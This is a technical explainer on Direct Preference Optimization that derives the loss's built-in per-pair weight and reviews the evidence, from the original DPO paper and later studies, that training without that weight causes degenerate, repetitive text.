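# Degenerate text from unweighted preference training, and the evidence for weighting the examples

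## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the weight it gives each example

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually train one first to predict the next word over a very large amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and often, after that, on comparisons between answers, so that it favours the kind people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method for the comparison stage. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, people took until about the autumn of that year to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research on this kind of training.

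DPO multiplies the training signal from each comparison by a weight. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues reported that a model trained without this weight wrote summaries that repeated a single word. They took this as a sign that the weight matters. Later papers rely on the DPO paper for this point. In *Pre-DPO*, for example, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite it when they remark that a constant weight can lead to degeneracy. How strongly the original observation supports this claim depends on what the weight is and what else is lost when it is removed.

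### The log-probability of a response

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below one is extremely small, so practitioners take logarithms and add. For a prompt x and a response y:

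log p(y | x) = log p(first token | x) + log p(second token | x, first token) + …

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the response has a log-probability of about −69 nats. Suppose training lowers that by 10 nats. The response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the average fall per token is only a tenth of a nat, which cuts the token's probability by about 10%. The log-probability of a long response can therefore change by tens of nats without any single token's probability changing much.

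The log-probability can never rise above zero, but it has no lower bound. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIXCE* that the softmax, which produces the token probabilities, gives only positive numbers. A model can therefore always make an unwanted response less likely than it already is.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one labelled preferred (y_w, for "win") and one labelled dispreferred (y_l, for "lose"). The labels may come from people, another model or an automatic score. Rafailov and colleagues used human choices for summaries of Reddit posts and automatic scores for film reviews. For the reviews, they sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one in each of the six possible pairs. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that recurs in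 this literature, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 chooses between the answers, as *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes.

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

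P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(y_w)) / (exp(r(y_w)) + exp(r(y_l))) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. (The model also presumes that all responses fall into a single order from worst to best, which human judgements need not do.)

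### From rewards to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then trained the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. A constant, beta, sets the strength of the penalty. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models that have to be in memory for this method.

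DPO rests on a piece of algebra that removes the reward model. For any reward, the best possible policy under that penalty has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r(y) / beta), and divide by a constant Z(x) so that everything sums to one. Solving that for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + beta × log Z(x)

The term with Z is intractable, since it involves a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for y_w and y_l, and it cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains is beta times a quantity that one can compute directly, the margin m:

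m = (log p(y_w) − log p_ref(y_w)) − (log p(y_l) − log p_ref(y_l))

(From here on the prompt is left implicit.) The margin measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the dispreferred one since training began. The DPO loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model then gives to the observed choice:

loss = −log σ(beta × m)

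### The gradient and the built-in weight

Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. To find that direction, we write z for beta × m and differentiate the loss, starting with the outermost function and working inward.

1. The loss −log σ(z) equals log(1 + exp(−z)). Its slope with respect to z is −1 / (1 + exp(z)), which is −σ(−z).
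2. Since z is beta times m, the slope with respect to m picks up a factor of beta.
3. The gradient of m with respect to the parameters is ∇log p(y_w) − ∇log p(y_l). The two reference terms drop out, because the reference model is frozen and its log-probabilities are constants.

Put together, and with the sign reversed because training moves downhill, each pair moves the parameters in proportion to

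beta × σ(−beta × m) × (∇log p(y_w) − ∇log p(y_l))

The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, which makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. The factor σ(−beta × m) is the built-in weight. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair contributes little once the model has moved far in the right direction on it, but counts for nearly the full amount if the model has moved in the wrong direction. The derivation in the DPO paper's appendix mistakenly swaps y_w and y_l inside the sigmoid, which would make the weight grow with the margin. The version in the main text is correct.

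How fast the weight fades depends on beta. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

| Margin in nats | Weight with beta 0.1 | Weight with beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 0.007 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

With the summarisation setting, then, a pair has almost no weight left once its margin reaches 10 nats. For a 40-token summary, that can take a shift of only a quarter of a nat per token in the log-probability of one of the two summaries. With the default setting, the same pair still has more than half its initial weight, and its margin must reach 50 nats before the weight falls as low.

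Beta also multiplies the weight, so it changes the overall size of the step as well as how quickly the weight fades as the margin grows. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives this coupling for a close relative of the DPO loss. At a margin of zero, the step with beta 0.5 is five times as large as with beta 0.1. The two steps are equal at about 5 nats, and by 10 nats the step with the larger beta is only an eighth the size of the other.

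Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, observed this fading while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on dialogue data. The weight, σ(−beta × m), began relatively high and declined before settling, and it declined faster with larger values of beta. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, plain DPO's win rate (corrected for answer length) fell from 19.2% with beta at 0.01 to 6.6% with beta at 0.8. This drop can't be attributed to the weight alone, because beta also changes the step size.

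The DPO paper describes the weight as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", where "wrong" means wrong relative to the reference model. For example, the reference model might give the preferred response a log-probability of −90 nats and the dispreferred one −60. If training raises the preferred response to −80 and leaves the other unchanged, the margin is 10 and, with beta 0.1, the weight drops to 0.27. The dispreferred response is still more likely under the trained model, by 20 nats.

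The model and its reference are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. This is true however well or badly the model ranks the pair. Pan and colleagues think these near-uniform weights waste data early in training. They instead use a model that has already been through preference training as the reference, so the weights differ from the first step.

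### The unweighted objective, and what goes with the weight

Delete the weight and the loss that remains is

unweighted loss = −(log p(y_w) − log p(y_l))

Training on the unweighted loss raises log p(y_w) and lowers log p(y_l) with the same weight on every pair at every step, whatever the model has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues used this loss as a baseline, with an optional constant between 0 and 1 on the second term, and called it "Unlikelihood". The name is unfortunate because the 2019 method they took it from penalises unwanted text with a different formula, −log(1 − p).

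At the first step, DPO's update for every pair is the unweighted update times beta/2, so the two methods move in exactly the same direction. This constant factor makes little difference under RMSprop, the optimiser that the DPO paper used, because RMSprop divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Any difference in outcome has to come from later steps, after the margins have moved away from zero and the weights have changed with them.

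Removing the weight also removes the reference model's influence on training. In the gradient above, p_ref appears only inside the sigmoid, so it can affect a DPO update only through the weight. Pan and colleagues accordingly call the reference model a "data weight adjuster". Adding the reference log-probabilities back into the unweighted loss would not change training, because they are constants and their gradient is zero. The unweighted objective therefore lacks two things that DPO has, a weight that shrinks as the model learns a pair and an anchor to the original model. If the unweighted run goes wrong, the comparison with DPO alone cannot show which of the two was needed.

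However, a loss can drop the reference model and still keep a weight. *SimPO* (2024) does this. Its weight is also a sigmoid, but it compares the current model's per-token log-probabilities for the two responses, and it is high when the model assigns a higher value to the dispreferred response. In the example above, if the responses were equally long, SimPO's weight would stay high where DPO's had dropped to 0.27. In principle, losses of this type make it possible to test fading and anchoring separately.

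### Three things that go by the name of weighting

Papers on preference training use "weighting" to mean at least three different operations, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

DPO's built-in weight is of the kind that a loss implies. Nobody adds it; it falls out of the derivative. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several methods share one template, in which a curve is applied to beta × m, and differ only in the curve. The implied weight is the steepness of its descent. With z again for beta × m:

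| Loss | Curve | Implied weight | At z = 0 | At z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | σ(−z) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 until z reaches 1, then 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO (squared loss) | (z − 1)² | 2(1 − z) | 2 | −4 |
| Unweighted | −z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The hinge loss gives a pair no weight once it reaches a set margin, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down if it overshoots its target. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) describes a bell-shaped weight in KTO, a method modelled on how people value gains and losses, so pairs the model has badly wrong also get little weight. The unweighted objective is a straight line. Tang and colleagues show that, near a margin of zero, the pull back towards the reference model comes from the curvature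 of the loss, which a straight line lacks.

An added weight is a factor that a designer applies to each pair, for instance because some labels are more trustworthy than others. It multiplies the built-in weight, or is the only weight if the loss has no built-in one. A fixed added weight can make some pairs count more than others, but it does not reproduce the effect of the built-in weight, which shrinks as the model learns.

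The remaining operation applies weights inside a pair. Xu and colleagues study a version of DPO that multiplies the dispreferred response's term by a factor between 0 and 1. At 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at 0 nothing explicitly pushes the dispreferred response down. The optional constant in the DPO paper's unweighted baseline is of this type, and so in effect is SimPO's division by length whenever the two responses differ in length. Weights can also apply to single tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who train on ordinary text rather than pairs, scale each token's contribution partly by the probability that the model already gives it. Because these inner weights alter the balance between raising one text and lowering the other, they change the direction in which the model moves, whereas a weight on a whole pair changes how far the model moves on that pair.

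### Degenerate text and two milder failures

Degenerate text is output that repeats words or phrases, cycles through forms of one word, or is otherwise meaningless. A model that produces it might summarise a post about a lost dog as "dog the the the the the the" or "walk walking walked walks walking walked". This definition is slightly narrower than that of Zhang and colleagues, who follow earlier work in also counting bland text, which is left out here because it still means something.

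Preference training is not the only cause of degenerate text. Zhang and colleagues describe how language models without it often loop when the software always picks the most likely continuation, and tend to become incoherent when it samples freely from all continuations. A looping sample is evidence about preference training only if the same model did not loop before that training with the same sampling settings.

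Likelihood displacement is a separate problem that can be detected without reading any output. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though training has reduced the loss. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. For example, if the preferred response falls from −50 to −60 nats and the dispreferred one falls from −55 to −95, the margin between them grows by 30 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely. *DPO-Shift* reports that after DPO both kinds of response lose probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

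The lost probability has to go to other text. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Those worse responses can still be fluent. When the researchers trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer, often rose sharply.

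With an ordinary loss of quality, the answers still make sense, but they are less accurate or less useful, and a judge picks them less often. Tang and colleagues found that win rates on a summarisation task first rose and then declined as models moved further from the reference, with every loss they tried. A lower win rate does not imply repetition. Displacement does not imply it either, because it leads to degenerate text only when the probability lost by the two responses moves to repeated or meaningless tokens.

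## The first report: repeated words from a baseline without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues found degenerate text in their Unlikelihood baseline, the unweighted objective with an optional constant, alpha, on the term for the dispreferred response. They used the baseline for only one of their three tasks, continuing film reviews. They left it out of the other two, summarising Reddit posts and answering a single query in a dialogue, because its responses were "generally meaningless". They printed two of its summaries as examples.

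### The film-review comparison

In the film-review task, GPT-2-large continued the first two to eight tokens of a review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on ordinary reviews, then trained it further with several methods. The 22 runs included unlikelihood training with alpha set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average classifier score, which served as the reward, and the average divergence from the reference model. The divergence is the number of nats by which the trained model's log-probability for its own output exceeds the reference model's.

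DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. The researchers give no figures for Unlikelihood in the text, but they kept it in the comparison. In their caption to the failed summaries, they limit the failure to "more complex problems such as summarization and dialogue", so Unlikelihood presumably wrote passable reviews with at least some values of alpha.

It would help to know which values of alpha produced the good reviews, because the baseline is the unweighted objective only when alpha is 1. When alpha is 0.05, the log probability of the dispreferred review has to fall by 20 nats to improve the loss as much as a one-nat rise for the preferred review, so early training is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred reviews. The loss has no lower bound for any alpha above zero, since log p(y_l) can fall forever, but a small alpha probably takes longer to do harm. If the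 good reviews came from the runs with small alpha, they are weak evidence about the unweighted objective.

The two averages are also a poor test for repetition. A sentiment classifier may well give a high score to a review that just repeats the word "wonderful" thirty times. The repetition would probably raise the divergence, but so would any other large change in style. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the outputs for summaries and dialogue, but they report no such check on the reviews.

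Rafailov and colleagues describe unweighted training, roughly, as safe on easy tasks and ruinous on hard ones. The review and summarisation tasks also differed in other ways. For summarisation, the other trained methods started from GPT-J, a much larger model with six billion parameters. The paired reviews came from the same fine-tuned model that the preference training started from, and one classifier labelled them all by the same standard. The paired summaries came from a different model, and human labellers chose between them. The researchers did not vary these things one at a time, so it's hard to say which of them kept the reviews from degenerating.

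### Two summaries made of "when"

The two printed summaries are of unrelated posts. In one post, a man worries because the woman he has been seeing did not answer his texts for a day. The baseline's summary begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" well over fifty times, with the letters "UB" appearing twice near the end. The other post is about accidentally kicking an old woman at a funeral. Its summary begins "when an old woman was tripping the" and then repeats "when" to the end.

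The researchers sampled both summaries at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the software draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. This rules out the most familiar cause of loops, which is software that always picks the most likely token. A word needs a probability of about 98.6% at each step to have an even chance of being drawn 50 times in a row, so the model must have put nearly all its probability on "when". Since this happened for two unrelated posts, the training had probably changed the model's behaviour in general and not just its response to one odd prompt. Both summaries open with words that fit their posts, so the output still depended partly on the prompt.

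The DPO summaries in the same appendix used a lower temperature of 0.25, but this difference does not give DPO an unfair advantage. A lower temperature favours likely words even more, so the baseline would almost certainly have repeated words at 0.25 too. On the same summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's temperature-0 summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time.

The contrast is so stark that two samples are enough to show that training without the weight can ruin a model, but they don't show how often this happens. Rafailov and colleagues give no failure rate and do not explain how they picked the samples. They print no failed response for dialogue, so the dialogue half of the claim rests on their description.

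They also leave out the settings used to produce the two summaries. For DPO they list a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, reached after a warm-up of 150 steps, and a batch size of 64, but they do not say whether the baseline used the same settings, how long it trained or what alpha was.

The training length is probably the most serious omission. With alpha at 1, the baseline and DPO start by moving the model in the same direction, so there must have been an early period when the baseline's summaries were about as good as DPO's. After that, the unweighted loss keeps pushing just as hard, and how far the model moves depends on when someone stops the run. If the summaries broke down after 200 steps, the unweighted objective is close to unusable, but if they broke down after 5,000, stopping early might have been enough to prevent it.

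### Missing weight or missing constraint

Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure in two ways. In their introduction, they write that DPO's weight "prevents the model degeneration" that they found with a naive objective. Later they are more careful, writing that their experiments "suggest the importance of this weighting", since a version without it "can cause the language model to degenerate". In the appendix, beside the samples, they attribute the meaningless output to "unconstrained likelihood minimization" and do not mention the weight.

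These explanations overlap, because a weight that fades as the margin grows also restrains how strongly training lowers the likelihood of unwanted text. The weight has the same effect in the method from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which trains only on unwanted text. Its weighted loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss for plain gradient ascent, which simply makes the text less likely.

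The two explanations still differ, because weights can favor some pairs over others without shrinking overall. Suppose someone rescaled DPO's weights at every step so that they averaged one half across the batch. Pairs with small margins would still count for more than pairs with large ones, but the average weight would never fall. If DPO models avoid degenerating because training concentrates on the pairs they get wrong, this version should work too. If they avoid it because the weights shrink as training proceeds, this version should eventually degenerate as the baseline did.

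In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the ramp loss. With beta at 0.1, it gives equal weight to every pair whose margin lies between −10 and 10 nats, and no weight to the rest. It therefore ignores pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas DPO gives them the most weight, though probably few pairs have margins that low. The researchers used the ramp loss to train a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from a dialogue dataset by the AI company Anthropic. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the reference answers 85.5% of the time, against 84.5% for DPO.

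A model that repeats one word could not score 85.5%, so a stop seems to be enough to prevent such repetition, without graded priorities. This favours the explanation in the appendix. The role of the reference model remains open, because the ramp loss, like DPO, measures its margins against that model.

The original comparison also does not show whether the missing weight alone caused the repeated words, because the baseline lacked both the weight and the reference model. Testing the weight alone would require a run that drops it but still keeps the trained model close to the reference model, for example with an explicit penalty on divergence, and Rafailov and colleagues report no such run.

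There is also reason to doubt that the weight alone can "prevent" degeneration, because the weight depends only on the margin, which does not change if both responses lose 100 nats. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an extreme case, a toy bag-of-words model that scores a text only by how often each word occurs in it. In this case DPO, with its weight in place, moves probability away from the preferred response and towards sequences made up entirely of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the dispreferred one.

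A model that ignores word order might be trained to prefer "lost my dog today" to "dog dog was lost". "My" and "today" each occur once more in the preferred text, so training shifts probability to strings like "my my today my". With a single pair of equally long texts, the weight changes the speed of this shift but not its direction, so training favours repetitive nonsense even with the weight. Real language models take word order into account, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly.

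In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) also argue that an excessive margin could lead to degeneration by suppressing the tokens of dispreferred responses too strongly when developers combine fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They support this plausible explanation with a simulation of how extreme probability ratios become, but they provide no degenerate text to examine.

### Reruns and repetitions of the claim

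Tuan and Wang (2024) come closest to a replication in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*. They used Rafailov and colleagues' DPO code to train Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on Anthropic's dialogue data. Rafailov and colleagues had used the smaller model for the same dialogue task, one of the two on which they reported meaningless output.

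Tuan and Wang saw no sign of collapse in their Unlikelihood runs. They tracked perplexity, which rises as the preferred responses become less probable per token, and the gap in probability between preferred and dispreferred responses. On both measures, Unlikelihood behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning. DPO was the outlier, with the widest gap but considerably higher perplexity.

This does not contradict the DPO paper, because Tuan and Wang used the 2019 penalty, −log(1 − p) for each token, which does little to lower a token's probability once it is already small. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) designed this penalty to reduce repetition in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, although the baseline that descends from it became known for repeating "when" endlessly. Crowdworkers preferred text from their combined version to text from standard training in 41 of 50 comparisons.

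The result fits the idea that the original baseline failed because its penalty never weakens. Tuan and Wang's objective had neither DPO's weight on pairs nor a reference model, yet the preferred responses stayed probable. But this is only weak support, because a model can have normal perplexity on existing responses and still loop when it writes its own. Tuan and Wang did have GPT-4 judge generated text, but they did not include any from the Unlikelihood model.

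Nishimori and colleagues tested the unweighted objective itself, which they call the unhinged loss, by training an image model on pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit is usually preferred. With clean labels, the model picked the larger digit in 77.7% of test pairs, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss that DPO uses. They then tested only the two best-scoring losses on language models, and the unhinged loss was not one of them.

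They prove that a family of losses, including the unhinged loss, produces a correct ranking of responses under ideal conditions, and that a model with such a ranking improves on its reference. One condition is that every possible pair of responses can appear in the training data. Preference data for language models come nowhere near this. The people who compared Reddit summaries presumably never saw a string of "when"s, so no pair in the data directly pushed its probability down.

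Other papers, like that of Pan and colleagues, repeat the claim without testing it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, state as background that the weight prevents degeneration. They plot DPO runs with beta between 0.02 and 0.2 to examine how the weight behaves, but all of these runs include the weight. They also report that DPO is fragile on some data and needs careful tuning to keep training from crashing, so in their experience the weight was not always enough to prevent this.

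## What the mathematics predicts with and without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues blamed the repeated "when" both on the missing weight and on an unconstrained push against dispreferred text. Small mathematical models of training help separate these explanations because they show how fast the preferred and dispreferred responses move apart and where the lost probability ends up. In these models, the weight mostly controls the speed and has much less influence on where the probability goes.

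### How fast the margin grows

Consider a single pair, and suppose that the margin m is the only thing that training changes. Its speed depends on the weight and on how strongly a small change in the parameters moves m. Hold the second factor constant, and choose the unit of time so that it equals one. Under the unweighted objective,

dm/dt = 1, so m = t

The loss is −m plus a constant, so it falls at the same rate forever and has no lower bound.

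DPO replaces the 1 with beta × σ(−beta × m). The margin then follows from three steps.

1. Since σ(−z) equals 1 / (1 + exp(z)), the speed is dm/dt = beta / (1 + exp(beta × m)).
2. Moving everything with m to one side gives (1 + exp(beta × m)) dm = beta dt.
3. Integrating from the start of training, where m and t are both zero, gives m + (exp(beta × m) − 1) / beta = beta × t.

The left side grows in proportion to training time t. Once beta × m is well above one, the exponential term dominates the left side, so the margin m is roughly log(beta² × t) / beta and grows logarithmically with training time. With beta at 0.1, training ten times as long adds about 23 nats to the margin.

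For a fair comparison, the run without DPO's weight should start at the same speed as the run with it, so every example gets a fixed weight of one half. Suppose this run gains 50 nats in its first 1,000 steps, with beta at 0.1.

| Training steps | Margin in nats, weight fixed at one half | Margin in nats, DPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 69 |

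DPO takes about 15 times as long as the constant-weight run to reach 50 nats, and about 1,100 times as long to reach 100. These ratios depend only on beta × m, so with beta at 0.5, DPO already takes about 15 times as long to reach 10 nats.

Most of a very large margin has to come from the dispreferred response. If the preferred response starts at −80 nats, it can contribute at most 80, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. The other 4,920 nats in the bottom row would come from lowering the probability of the dispreferred response, even after the model had almost no chance of writing it. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves a similar contrast between steady and logarithmic drift for training on unwanted text alone.

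Neither run converges. The DPO loss has a lower bound of zero, but it approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. For a single pair, then, the weight makes the updates smaller as the margin grows but never stops them entirely.

### DPO with a very small beta

The two objectives are the ends of a scale, and beta sets the position on it. For small values of beta × m, the DPO loss expands to

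−log σ(beta × m) = log 2 − beta × m / 2 + beta² × m² / 8 − …

Subtracting the constant log 2, which has no gradient, and multiplying by 2/beta leaves −m + beta × m² / 4 − …, and as beta goes to zero with the margin held in a fixed range, only −m remains, which is the unweighted loss up to a constant. The rescaling matters because the gradient shrinks along with beta, so without a higher learning rate, plain gradient descent would train very slowly.

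This fits beta's role in the derivation of DPO, where it sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Taking beta to zero removes the penalty.

A DPO run is close to unweighted as long as beta × m stays small. With beta at 0.001, a pair whose margin has reached 100 nats still has a weight of 0.475, compared with 0.5 at the start. With beta at 0.01, the weight is 0.38 at 50 nats. Qu and colleagues got their best AlpacaEval result with beta at 0.01, so a weight that fades slowly does not by itself ruin a model. How close their run came to the unweighted objective depends on the margins it reached.

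This also gives an easy test, which is to lower beta in stages, raise the learning rate to match, and record the margin at which the text breaks down. If the weight is what protects the model, the text should break down earlier in training as beta falls.

### A penalty that limits itself

The unweighted objective lowers log p(y_l) with constant force. The 2019 penalty of Welleck and colleagues, −log(1 − p), weakens as p falls. Its gradient is

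∇p / (1 − p) = p / (1 − p) × ∇log p

so it lowers log p with a force of p / (1 − p).

| Token's probability | Force when minimising log p | Force of the 2019 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The 2019 penalty is severe when the model gives a token high probability and almost vanishes when that probability is already very low. In the same kind of one-variable model as before, log p then falls only logarithmically with training time. DPO's weight slows the fall in a similar way, but it shrinks as the pair's margin grows relative to the reference model, not as the token itself becomes unlikely. At the start of training, the weight is therefore one half even for a dispreferred response that the model would almost never write.

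To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues kept the usual training on the correct next token and penalised, at each position, every other token that had already appeared in the context. They measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences in a continuation that duplicate earlier ones. The models always chose the most likely token. An ordinary model scored 44% and human text 0.6%. The penalty lowered the model's score to 28%, and a further 1,500 updates, half of which penalised repeats in the model's own continuations, lowered it to 6%. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

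In that setting the penalised tokens were mistakes. Dispreferred responses are mostly ordinary language and share many words with the preferred ones, so penalising them is riskier. Tuan and Wang analysed this case by separating positions where the two responses have the same token from positions where they differ.

At a shared position, the 2019 loss pushes the token up with a force of 1 and down with a force of p / (1 − p), multiplied by a penalty coefficient the developer sets. With a coefficient of 1, the forces balance at a probability of 50%, and a word such as "the", where the model rightly gives it a 90% probability, is pushed down nine times as hard as it is pushed up. Tuan and Wang consider this a reason the loss can easily break a model's language. Their Pythia runs on dialogue showed no such damage in perplexity, but they tuned the coefficient over values from 0.05 to 5, and at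 0.05 the forces balance at 95%, where the penalty does little harm.

For DPO, they find that where the two responses differ, training moves probability from the dispreferred token to the preferred one and hardly changes the other tokens. Where the responses share a token, they find that DPO lowers its probability in both once the preferred response is the more probable. This second result is less secure, because it treats the gradients of the two responses' probabilities as equal while letting the probabilities themselves differ. If the contexts are so similar that the model makes the same prediction in both, the upward and downward pushes on the shared token's log-probability cancel, and DPO should leave its probability unchanged.

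Tuan and Wang's experiment on CausalDialogue, a set of branching conversations, is an extreme case of sharing, because the "good" and "bad" examples contain the same response and differ slightly in what came before it. DPO learned almost nothing, as both versions of the analysis predict. The test is rather insensitive, since it measured the gap between good and bad examples in raw probability. For long responses, this gap is close to zero even if one example is a thousand times more likely than the other.

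A third loss in their comparison, ExMATE, is more telling. The two had developed it earlier with other colleagues. It rewards the preferred response as in ordinary fine-tuning and penalises the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's per-token probabilities, so the penalty weakens in proportion to that mean. ExMATE has no margin-based weight and no reference model. When GPT-4 compared responses from 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models trained on the Anthropic data, it preferred ExMATE to DPO in 47% of cases and DPO in 40%. When both models had a first stage of training, with ExMATE or ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, the version with ExMATE won 56% to 38%.

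A model stuck on one word could hardly win such a comparison, so this is fairly good evidence that coherent text requires neither DPO's weight nor its reference model, as long as the push against dispreferred text fades in some other way.

### The squeezing effect

Speed matters less if the probability taken from a dispreferred response moves to harmless responses. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which builds on a paper with Danica Sutherland, explains why it often does not.

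A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A training step that lowers the log-probability of token j reduces that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_j and raises the logit of every other token i in proportion to its probability, p_i. The most probable of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase.

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and take one step of size 1 against the third.

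1. The logits change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9.
2. Each probability gets multiplied by the exponential of its change, which gives 1.09, 0.40 and 0.04.
3. Dividing by the total, 1.54, gives new probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03.

The penalised token lost 7 percentage points, but the favourite gained 11. The other 4 came from the second token, which was not penalised. After four more such steps, the favourite had about 98% of the probability, even though the penalised token started with only 10%. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

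The process continues because, even when p_j is almost zero, each step still lowers the penalised token's logit by nearly one unit and raises the favourite's logit by the favourite's own probability. The 2019 penalty multiplies these changes by p_j / (1 − p_j), which is 0.11 in the example. The first step would therefore move the probabilities only to about 0.62, 0.30 and 0.09, and later steps would be smaller still.

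Ren analyses a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer and the features feeding into it stay fixed. In this model, the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. Other likely tokens tend to gain, while unlikely ones tend to lose. Squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already sharply peaked, as is common after pretraining, and when the penalised token was unlikely to begin with.

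#### Why the preferred response does not cancel it

Preference training raises one response while lowering the other, which removes the problem at a single position. In the example, a step of size 1 towards the second token changes the logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. Adding the step against the third token makes the total change 0, +1 and −1. The favourite's logit no longer moves, and the probabilities become about 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, as the trainer wanted.

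This cancellation requires both steps to start from the same context, which two responses to one prompt share only until their first different word. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the upward and downward pushes cancel at "I", but after the next word they act on different predictions. Razin and colleagues, who trace falling probabilities to similar embeddings of the two responses, had objected that a one-step analysis cannot describe DPO. Ren accepts that the effect has to build up over many steps and positions.

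To test whether it does, Ren trained a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were random and equally long, so there was nothing to learn. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Training on both, pushing the preferred sequences up and the dispreferred ones down with equal force, concentrated probability on one or a few tokens in each context. The upward pushes were spread over many continuations, while the downward pushes kept shifting probability to whichever token was already most likely. The experiment used no fading weight, so it is close to the unweighted objective.

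#### Evidence from language models

Ren also looked for the effect in real DPO training, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to about three billion parameters. For each of 500 training prompts, Ren tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrasings and ungrammatical strings. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, switching to DPO at the same learning rate made most of these probabilities fall much faster than further fine-tuning did. Even scrambled text that resembled neither the preferred nor the rejected response lost probability quickly, which suggests that DPO pushes down the probabilities of responses in general.

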